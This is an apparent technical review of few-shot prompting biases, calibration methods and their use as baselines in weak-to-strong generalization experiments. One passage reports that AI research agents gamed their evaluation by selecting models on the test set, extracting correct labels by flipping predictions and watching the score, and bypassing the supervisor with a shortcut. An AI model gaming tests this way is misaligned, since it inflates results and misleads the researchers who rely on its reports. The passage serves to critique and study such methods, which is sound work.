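Majority label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often in the demonstrations. When the prompt contained more positive than negative reviews, GPT-3 2.7B answered "positive" far too often on a balanced test set. A single demonstration is the extreme case because the prompt contains only one label. On AGNews, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, the model scored 44.7% with no demonstrations and 33.0% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the label it has just seen. The model also repeated answers from the prompt on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge with no fixed set of labels. Half of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although a repeat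 was correct only a quarter of the time.

Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh a majority of examples with a different label. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. On LAMA, the model repeated the first answer in the prompt 8.5 percentage points too often and the last one 16.1 points too often.

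Common token bias comes from pretraining rather than the prompt. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". How often the model chose a category correlated with how often the category's name appears on the web (r = 0.67). The label A may have a similar advantage over B because "a" is also an English word.

Balancing the labels in the prompt removes the majority label, but one label still has to come last, and the effect of that is hard to predict. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an "anti-recency" bias in Qwen2.5 models, where a new demonstration shifted predictions away from its own label. The effect weakened as the number of demonstrations increased from 3 to 20. Experimenters therefore have to measure the bias for their own model and prompt,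 because even its direction may differ from the 2021 results.

### The order of the demonstrations

Recency bias helps explain why the order of the demonstrations matters. When Zhao and colleagues tried four SST-2 demonstrations in every order, GPT-3 2.7B scored from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another test, with one negative and one positive review in the prompt, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first.

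*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports similar tests on GPT-3 and on GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways. On SST-2, GPT-2 1.5B scored over 90% with some orders and close to chance with others. Adding demonstrations raised average accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

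"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" found no rule for choosing a good order. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on GPT-2 1.5B but 51.6% on GPT-2 0.8B, and the rankings of the 24 orders for GPT-3 2.7B and 175B were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label.

This suggested a way to choose orders without labelled data. The model first writes some example inputs of its own. It then labels them using each order in turn, and the experimenter keeps the orders with the highest entropy:

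$$ H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v $$

where p_v is the share of inputs that received label v. Entropy is highest when the model uses every label equally often. On SST-2, the four highest-scoring orders raised GPT-2 1.5B from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best four chosen using correct labels. The method suits a test set with balanced labels. If one label really is much more common, it could favour the wrong orders.

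In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the order test on newer models. For each task, they used ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations, put each set in ten random orders and scored every prompt on 500 test items. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across orders, in percentage points, for base models from two families.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
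|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven datasets | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| AGNews | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

These effects are much smaller than in 2021, when GPT-2 1.5B had a standard deviation of 7.3 points on AGNews and 10.8 on SST-2. The newer models were trained on far more text, and the prompts had more demonstrations, with equal numbers for each label in classification tasks. Order still matters, because with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten random orders will typically beat the worst by about 6 points, which is as large as many reported gains from new methods. Changing the demonstrations had only a slightly larger effect than reordering them.

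The smallest models also gained most from a good order. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders and chose the best using 1,000 labelled examples. For classifying newspaper articles into nine topics, this raised Qwen2.5 0.5B's score from an average of 26.3% to 36.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 62.5% to 64.7%. Orders chosen for one set of maths problems were no better than average on another, so the search has to be repeated for each dataset. About 250 labelled examples were enough to choose a good order, but a baseline that uses 250 labels is no longer a few-label method. It would be fairer to compare it with fine-tuning on the same labels.

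### Formatting and the trailing space

A prompt's format includes its field names, punctuation, line breaks and label words. Lu and colleagues tested four formats on SST-2 and averaged the results over different orders of the examples. When they changed the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", GPT-2 1.5B's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 54.5%, while GPT-2 0.3B's rose from 61.0% to 68.3%. These averages have standard deviations of 8 to 13 points, so the smaller model's gain could be noise, but the larger model clearly did not benefit from the format that seemed to help the smaller one.

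Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested formatting changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. These changes moved few-shot accuracy by up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, which is slightly above the size range considered here. That was the most extreme case, so it is not a good guide to the typical effect. Sensitivity to formatting persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. A format's score on one model was also only weakly related to its score on another, so a comparison of two models in a single format may mostly reflect which model the format suits.

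In a recent example, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the code for Internal Coherence Maximization, the search procedure described earlier, ended with a space. They were using Llama 3.1 base models, whose tokenizer treats " True", including the leading space, as one token. When a prompt already ends in a space, the next token would have to be "True" without the space. A separate space followed by "True" is rare in the training text because the tokenizer would have joined them. Numbers, however, often follow a separate space.

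The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with a space, it continued with a distance in kilometres. On the actual tasks, when the prompt ended with a space and had no demonstrations, the most likely next tokens were also mainly numbers. The model still gave " True" and " False" more probability than the same words without the leading space, even though this would put two spaces in a row.

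Removing the space at the end of the prompt improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The few-shot gain may be larger because the demonstrations set a pattern in which the space is tokenized together with the label, and a separate space token at the end of the prompt breaks that pattern.

The space also complicates comparisons between methods. Shrivastava and colleagues compared their simple methods with published scores for Internal Coherence Maximization, but warn that those scores may have been lower because the prompts included the space. They also measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on one dataset, where the original work reported about 65%. They are unsure why, but suggest prompt format may be part of the reason.

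### Several wordings of one answer

Comparing the probabilities of whole words or phrases can also distort scores. Suppose the options are "computer" and "radio", and the model gives "computer" a probability of 0.15, "radio" 0.20 and "PC" 0.30. "Computer" and "PC" mean the same thing here and total 0.45, but "PC" is not an option, so the experimenter records "radio". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability in the same kind of task when the particular question is left out. This compensates for an option that is always improbable because people usually word it differently.

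*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a measure of the competition:

$$ \text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell) - P(\ell) \right) $$

where ℓ is an answer option and G_ℓ is the set of all its wordings, including ℓ itself. Nobody can list every wording, but there is a simple upper limit, which is the total probability of everything other than the listed options. If this total is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, competition can't have changed the prediction.

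In the first example in this report, A had a probability of 0.12 and B had 0.36, leaving 0.52 for other tokens. The gap between A and B is 0.24, which is less than 0.52, so the test does not rule out competition. If demonstrations raised A to 0.30 and B to 0.62, only 0.08 would remain, which is less than the new gap of 0.32.

Competition is therefore mainly a problem for zero-shot prompts and free-form answers. Tan and colleagues note that with demonstrations, the probabilities of the label tokens usually add up to nearly 1. Single letters also have few alternative wordings. Part of a rise in accuracy from zero-shot to few-shot can come from reducing competition rather than from the model judging the answers better. But according to the 2023 paper, moving probability onto the listed options does not always improve accuracy.

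### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, estimates a model's preference for each label and then removes it. (In statistics, calibration more often means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a different aim.) The method can be derived from one assumption, that the bias multiplies the odds of A by the same factor β on every question:

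$$ \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \beta \times \frac{q(A)}{q(B)} $$

Here p is the probability that the model gives and q is what it would give without the bias. To find β, the experimenter keeps the demonstrations but replaces the question with a content-free input, such as "N/A". Nothing in this input favours either answer, so q(A) and q(B) should be equal, and β is simply the ratio of the two probabilities that the model gives, p₀(A)/p₀(B). Substituting this into the first equation and rescaling gives

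$$ q(A) = \frac{p(A)/p_0(A)}{p(A)/p_0(A) + p(B)/p_0(B)} $$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B on a content-free input, and 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B on the real question. Dividing the real-question probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B. The prediction changes from A to B because the model gave A less probability on the real question than on the content-free input.

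Calibration subtracts the content-free margin of 0.85 from the question's margin of 0.41, leaving −0.44. With two labels, this is the same as raising the cutoff for A from 0.5 to 0.7. Calibration requires no labelled data beyond the demonstrations, and only a few extra model runs per prompt.

Calibration's weak point is its assumption that the content-free input is neutral. In one test on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs ("N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string), which gave 79.0%. For a choice between two answers, the experimenter would have to replace the question and both answers with content-free text, and the resulting prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

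Batch calibration, a later method from Zhou and colleagues (2023), estimates the model's label preference from its average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled questions instead of artificial inputs. If A averages 0.7, the experimenter divides A's probability by 0.7 and the other label's by 0.3, as before. This treats any imbalance in the predictions as bias, so it will introduce errors if A really is the correct answer to 70% of the questions.

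### Averaging over both orders of the answers

When the task is to choose between two answers, the experimenter can also ask each question twice, swapping the answers the second time. Let m₁ be the margin for A over B in the original order and m₂ the margin after the swap. If d is the model's preference for the first answer because of its content, and b is its preference for whatever is in position A, then

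$$ m_1 = d + b, \qquad m_2 = -d + b $$

and so

$$ d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2} $$

For example, the model might give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 in the original order, then A 0.75 and B 0.25 after the swap. It chooses A both times, so its answer changes with the order. The margins are 0.41 and 1.10, which give d = −0.35 and b = 0.75. The value of d shows a slight preference for the answer that was originally B, with a probability of about 0.59, and b shows a much stronger preference for position A.

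Scoring each question with the answers in both orders needs no content-free input and allows the bias to differ between questions. However, it takes twice as much computation and does not apply when the model judges one statement at a time as true or false. It also removes only preferences for a position or a letter. A preference for longer answers remains in d, because it moves with the longer answer when the two are swapped.

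### How much the repairs recover in small models

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that contextual calibration produced large gains. This table gives their accuracy figures, in per cent, with eight demonstrations, before and after calibration. The TREC task classifies questions into six types by the kind of answer they ask for.

| Dataset | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
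| SST-2 | 54.5 → 64.6 | 54.0 → 82.0 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| AGNews | 57.1 → 63.1 | 50.8 → 72.7 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| TREC | 32.7 → 44.1 | 29.3 → 44.3 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| DBPedia | 66.0 → 74.3 | 72.6 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| CB | 48.9 → 63.2 | 43.9 → 53.0 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE | 54.9 → 57.7 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 66.2 → 65.5 |

Calibration raised GPT-3 2.7B's score on SST-2 from near chance to 82%, so the model could already separate positive from negative reviews fairly well. Using the uncalibrated score as a baseline would have understated its performance by 28 points. Calibration didn't improve the 175B model's score on SST-2 but raised its score on TREC by 21 points, so few-shot scores can still be distorted in larger models.

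Calibration was less reliable without demonstrations. It raised GPT-2 1.5B's accuracy from 60.0% to 82.0% on SST-2 but lowered it from 44.6% to 17.9% on CB. When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to GPT-2 1.5B with demonstrations, average accuracy rose a lot, but accuracy still varied widely depending on the order of the demonstrations.

Newer small models have less to gain from calibration. Tan and colleagues tested both kinds on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, with three demonstrations. In MNLI, as in RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it judges whether a sentence answers a question. The last dataset consists of YouTube comments, some of them spam.

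| Dataset | 3B, none | 3B, contextual | 3B, batch | 7B, none | 7B, contextual | 7B, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.8 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| RTE | 75.8 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| QNLI | 72.7 | 69.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 80.3 |
| YouTube | 86.5 | 78.8 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| Average of eight datasets | 74.1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.8 |

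Contextual calibration lowered the 3B model's average at every number of demonstrations from one to five, and changed the 7B model's by less than a point in either direction. Batch calibration raised both averages every time, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Tan and colleagues chose demonstrations that shared words with each question, so the results might differ for a fixed prompt. Still, these results are a good reason to report scores with and without calibration instead of assuming the calibrated score is better. Their own method had larger average gains, of 4.6 and 3.5 points, but it trains a small network on labelled examples, so it is not a simple prompting baseline.

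For a fixed prompt and two labels, calibration can't help a model separate the two kinds of question, because it moves every margin by the same amount. A model with an AUROC of 50% still has one of 50% afterwards. Calibration also can't make the model learn the task. Choosing a better order or format can change the AUROC, but only if some prompt brings out the ability. On RTE, GPT-2 1.5B averaged 55.0% over different orders and 58.2% with the best ones, compared with 52.7% for always giving the more common label. Lu and colleagues suggest that for models of this size on such tasks, there may be no good prompt to find.

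Qwen2.5 3B scored 75.8% on RTE without calibration, more than GPT-3 175B did, so the limit is not a fixed number of parameters. Better training is the obvious explanation. RTE is also an old public dataset, so some of its questions may have been in Qwen's training data.

Larger models tend to be less sensitive to their prompts, but with many exceptions. On SST-2, the standard deviation in Lu and colleagues' tests fell from 10.7 points for GPT-3 2.7B to 0.6 for GPT-3 175B. On Subj, a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it rose from 2.9 to 7.3. The smaller model's Subj scores were stable only because they were at chance (49.1%), so a stable score doesn't by itself show that a prompt is good. In newer experiments by Li and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia, far below the 63.9% of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. With its best order,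 the 8B model reached 63.7%.

Task difficulty may matter as much as model size, because a model of any size will change its answers easily when its margins on a hard task are small. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, made small changes to test inputs and counted how often a model's answer changed. Across prompts and models, most of them instruction-tuned or chat models, lower accuracy went with more frequent changes (a correlation of −0.88). The correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always gave their most probable token, which is closer to how the experiments in this section score answers.

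More demonstrations can also make a label preference worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) asked instruction-tuned models to sort software requirements into functional and non-functional ones. With more than 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.2 3B either labelled every item "functional" or appeared to guess. Even in its best setting, it correctly labelled 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the non-functional ones, while Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled 94% and 96%, respectively. The 3B model may have been unable to tell the two types apart, or its cutoff may have been in the wrong place. Determining which would require its margins as well as its written labels.

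## Few-shot prompting in weak-to-strong experiments

A weak-to-strong experiment measures how accurate a strong model is after training only on a weaker model's labels. If a few-shot prompt gets the same answers from the strong model, the training has added little, so Burns and colleagues compared prompting with training when they introduced the setup. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, whose AI agents achieved much larger gains in 2026, left few-shot prompting out of their main experiments.

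### The original experiment

The original experiment used only base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred. They turned each language benchmark into a task with two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%.

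For these benchmarks, they fine-tuned the weak supervisor on correct labels for half of the training data, then trained the student on the supervisor's predictions for the other half. These predictions were probabilities, so if the supervisor gave "true" a probability of 0.6, the student's target for "true" was 0.6 rather than 1.

For fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues also replaced the language model's last layer, which scores every token in its vocabulary, with a layer that had only two outputs. The fine-tuned model therefore couldn't put probability on tokens that weren't answers, and training on labels also adjusted its cutoff between the two answers. A prompted model has neither advantage, so part of any lead for fine-tuning may come from avoiding the distortions described in the previous section rather than from better judgement.

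On the language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered over half. On ChatGPT preferences, they usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

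### Five demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

These gains may have occurred because the tasks were easy to elicit, so almost any method would have worked. To check this, Burns and colleagues ran zero-shot and five-shot prompts on seven of the 22 benchmarks. They tried the five-shot prompts with correct labels and with labels from the weak supervisor.

| Method | Labels | Most smaller students | Largest students |
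|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Poor | Much better |
| Five-shot prompt | Correct | Poor | Competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many tasks |
| Five-shot prompt | Weak | Worse than fine-tuning on weak labels | As good as fine-tuning on weak labels, or better |
| Fine-tuning with confidence loss | Weak | Better than the five-shot prompt with weak labels | Still generally better than that prompt |

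In the version of the paper published at a 2024 conference, Burns and colleagues report that a few-shot prompt with correct labels becomes competitive with fine-tuning on weak labels only at the very largest model sizes. At small and intermediate sizes, fine-tuning with the confidence loss was significantly better than prompting. This claim and the earlier one can both be true, but this one is more modest and gives less support for using a few-shot score as a ceiling.

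The models in today's testbeds are hard to place in this comparison. Burns and colleagues plot their students by pretraining compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's, and compute depends on both parameter count and the amount of training text. Qwen3-4B-Base has few parameters but a very large training set, so its parameter count alone doesn't show which of their students it resembles.

The smaller students may have scored poorly because they lacked the knowledge, preferred one label regardless of the question, or needed more than five demonstrations. The calibration experiments showed that accuracy does not distinguish between these explanations. The results are therefore better evidence of how small models perform with one kind of five-shot prompt than of the best they could do with prompting.

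Students were less accurate with weak labels in the prompt than with correct ones, so at least some students were using the labels. Five weak labels are also a noisy sample. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a five-shot prompt contains 1.5 wrong labels on average and has an 83% chance of containing at least one. A student fine-tuned on thousands of weak labels can average out independent errors, but it can still learn the supervisor's consistent mistakes.

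### An untrained model that beat a trained one

The chess results show why papers should report a prompting baseline alongside PGR (the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers). These models' pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. Burns and colleagues could therefore pose a puzzle zero-shot, in a format the model had learned well, by listing the moves that led to the position and letting the model continue.

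In some cases, a student trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model with this prompt and no further training.

A student can have a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) even if training made it less accurate. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the student 20% and the ceiling model 60%. The student's PGR is 0.2, which looks like a modest success. But if the untrained model solves 30% with a zero-shot prompt, its PGR is 0.4, and training lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

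The five-shot comparison did not include the preference task, the one most similar to later alignment testbeds. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent comparisons between responses. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised PGR on that task by about 10 to 20 percentage points. This suggests that preference judgements are harder to elicit from a base model than most of the benchmark tasks, so good few-shot performance on the benchmarks may not carry over to preference judgements.

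### Whether pretraining had already taught the tasks

A model may score well with few-shot prompting only because its pretraining data included the task. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks, because web pages contain many science questions with answers. A prompt would then only have to cue a task the model had already learned.

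This matters because the experiment is meant to stand in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. Such a system might have learned things that nobody has written down, and a prompt that resembles ordinary text might not bring them out. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "pretraining leakage", and warn that it could make all their results too optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in text.

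Burns and colleagues answer with an experiment on images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The student was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the DINO model's activations as input. They report that training the probe on AlexNet's labels recovered between about 40% and 60% of the gap. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out abilities that were not demonstrated in a model's pretraining data.

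However, this experiment can't test the conjecture about prompting, because the DINO models don't take prompts. A test with language models would need a task that a model can already do but that isn't written down in its training data. Such tasks are hard to find. The bit-string rules described earlier were new to Qwen3, but it had to learn them from the prompt, so they don't test elicitation.

Pretraining leakage is a good reason not to assume that prompting will work as well on future systems, but it does little to justify leaving a few-shot baseline out of a current experiment. If the model has seen the task in pretraining, a new elicitation method benefits from that too, and the researchers still have to show that their method brings out more than a prompt does.

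### Nine agents and a 4-billion-parameter student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, the pair described earlier. They built three testbeds, each with two labels and two test sets. One test set was similar to the training data and the other was deliberately different.

| Testbed | Training data and similar test set | Different test set |
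|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Maths verification | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding verification | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The model chooses the better of two responses in the chat testbed and judges whether a solution is correct in the other two. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to make the testbeds resistant to shortcuts. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't score well just by marking the hard ones incorrect.

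They compared the agents with five baselines:

- Fine-tuning the student on all the supervisor's labels.
- Fine-tuning it only on labels the supervisor was confident about.
- Unsupervised elicitation, which uses the student's own knowledge to label the data. Their version was based on zero-shot prompts.
- Critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.
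- A zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had already optimised heavily for its own base models.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the first four methods, and their best PGR on the chat testbed was 0.23. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2 across the testbeds. The agents, each starting from a different and deliberately vague research direction, reached 0.97 on chat within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

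### A zero-shot prompt inside a training method

Several of the agents' methods used the student's own judgement to correct the supervisor's labels. One of them, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues call EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78 and works as follows:

1. Prompt the base model with each question in several wordings and with the answers in both orders, and record the margin between A and B each time.
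2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each question, using its confidence, the size and stability of the margins, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the supervisor's label with the base model's margin, using Bayes' theorem, to get a corrected probability for each answer.
4. Fine-tune the student on the corrected labels. Then use its predictions to improve the estimates and go through the process again.

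A simplified example with invented numbers shows how step 3 can overturn a label. Suppose the supervisor chooses A. On questions like this one, it chooses A 60% of the time when A is correct and 40% of the time when B is correct, so its choice multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the base model's average margin is −1.5, its odds of A are e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The combined odds are about 0.33, a probability of about 25%, so the corrected label favours B.

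The method therefore depends on how well the prompt brings out the base model's judgement. With a margin of only −0.1, the base model's odds would be 0.90 and the combined odds 1.36. A would have a probability of 58%, and the supervisor's mistake would stay in the training data.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, used a probe to find a direction in the student's activations that might separate true answers from false ones. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Wen, Qiu and colleagues outline five methods in pseudocode, and none of the outlines has a step that adds demonstrations to a prompt.

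The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were also using the test set to select methods. In an extreme case, one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that did best on the test set, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying entries of this last kind.

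### The unused few-shot baseline

The released code includes a few-shot version of the unsupervised elicitation baseline. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the project's documentation, lists it as "ue_fewshot", alongside "ue_zeroshot". According to this summary, the main experiments omitted the few-shot version because Qwen3-4B-Base has limited few-shot capabilities. Another summary, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, describes few-shot learning as less effective on small models like this one.

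Neither summary gives a score to support the claim that this model is too weak for few-shot prompting, and neither do the accounts published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues and by Anthropic. The release contains a file of precomputed baseline results, which may include the score.

A score for this baseline would still leave some uncertainty about how well the model uses demonstrations, because the baseline's name suggests that the model labels them itself. If its zero-shot labels are poor, the demonstrations will be poor too, even if the model could make good use of correct ones. Internal Coherence Maximization, the label-free search described earlier, also depends on demonstrations, which a zero-shot version of unsupervised elicitation leaves out.

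Wen, Qiu and colleagues claim more broadly that directions involving in-context learning or reinforcement learning mostly failed because small models are too limited, and that both might work on more capable models. They do not say how many attempts this claim covers. Their counts of the agents' ideas, which they sorted into eleven families to measure diversity, don't show this either, because no family was specific to in-context learning.

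The claim is plausible because it fits the smaller students' poor five-shot scores in the original experiment, and preference judgements may be harder to elicit than those benchmark tasks. But Qwen3-4B-Base learned something from demonstrations on the bit-string rules, so the failures may be due more to the particular task, labels or prompt.

The optimised zero-shot prompt is a stronger baseline than many papers include, but it does not replace a few-shot baseline. Anthropic developed the prompt for its own base models, and the format may not suit Qwen3.

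### Results on mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods from the chat testbed on the maths and code testbeds. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

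The method that failed on code relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues found to be much weaker on code than on maths. The model may be unable to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, or it may have this ability but not show it with a zero-shot prompt. They don't determine which. Training on correct labels gives some indication of what the model can do, since PGR requires the model trained this way to score above the supervisor. A few-shot prompt with correct labels would show whether better prompting could bring out any more of that ability.

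The test on Claude Sonnet 4 used human preferences about chat responses and Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's article describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as a version of EM Posterior, whose PGR on the small models was 0.78. The methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on Sonnet 4.

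Their explanation, that the base model's margins were too weak, matches the example with a margin of −0.1. If so, the student would have trained on much the same labels as before. They suggest replacing the single-token choice by letting the model reason before it answers, or by comparing the probabilities of longer continuations. Adding demonstrations to the prompt would also be easy to try, and especially worthwhile if they are right that in-context learning might work better in more capable models. The half-point gain may show only that one prompt did not work, not that the method doesn't scale.

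### What a few-shot score would change

For a method that trains directly on the supervisor's labels, a few-shot baseline only affects how impressive the PGR is. Calculating a PGR for the prompt as well is the simplest way to show this. In the earlier example, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%. This table shows how far each would be ahead of a few-shot prompt, using invented accuracies for the prompt.

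| Few-shot accuracy | Few-shot PGR | Lead of a method at 0.23 | Lead of a method at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | −0.10 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 64% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| 78% | 0.90 | −0.67 | 0.07 |

A few-shot prompt, the missing baseline, could match the agents' PGR of 0.97 only by doing almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, which is unlikely for a model of this size given the original experiment. It is much more likely to beat the human result. A prompt with a PGR of 0.5 would score twice as high as anything the two researchers achieved in a week, and would cut the agents' lead over the best simple method from 0.74 to 0.47.

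Weak-to-strong methods may not train on correct labels, so comparing them with a few-shot prompt is fair only if the prompt's labels come from the weak supervisor or the model itself, or are random. A prompt with correct labels can instead be used to test whether the model can learn from demonstrations at all.

A poor prompt can lower the PGR itself when the method depends on prompting. EM Posterior starts from the base model's zero-shot margins, so a better prompt could improve its training labels and make the student more accurate. The same applies to unsupervised elicitation, one of the human baselines. If demonstrations would have improved its labels, the human baseline PGR of 0.23 understates what the researchers could have achieved with methods they already had.

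Few-shot prompting can also show that the ceiling is too low. Fine-tuning on correct labels is meant to elicit everything the student knows about the task, but it can fall short if the training data is limited or the training settings are poor. If a few-shot prompt scores 84% when the ceiling is 80%, its PGR is 1.2, and the true gap is larger than the one measured. A student at 79.4% would then have recovered about 81% of the gap between the supervisor and the prompt, compared with 97% of the gap to the original ceiling. A low ceiling is most likely with large models, where five demonstrations could already compete with fine-tuning.

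The missing score matters most for the directions that failed. If correctly labelled demonstrations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on chat preferences by, say, 10 points, the model's limits would be a less convincing explanation for the failure. The model and the labelled data are public, so anyone can run this check without training.

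## Few-shot prompts when no trusted labels exist

For tasks where nobody can supply correct labels, researchers have tried few-shot prompts with labels found by a search, drawn at random, or predicted by the model.

### How internal coherence maximization labels a dataset

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search-based approach, starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct", and looks for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues score each candidate set in two ways.

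Mutual predictability measures how well the labels predict one another. The experimenter removes one label, shows the model all the other labelled items as demonstrations, and records the probability that the model gives the removed label. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$ \mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled items}) $$

Calling every claim true would score well on this measure, because each demonstration would then predict the next. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, I(D). For example, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be correct, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The full score is

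$$ U(D) = \alpha \, \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D) $$

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search is too slow.

Four claims illustrate the mutual predictability score: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Ruling out contradictions leaves four possible labellings. The score is higher for the two that label the claims favouring honesty and correct code both "true" or both "false". The choice between these two depends on the model's existing concept of "harmless". If that concept is wrong, the search can settle on labels that are consistent but all wrong.

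Trying every labelling of a thousand items is impossible, so ICM builds up the set one item at a time:

1. Choose a few items, typically eight, give them random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Choose another item, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to items already in the set. The search can also return to a labelled item and correct it.
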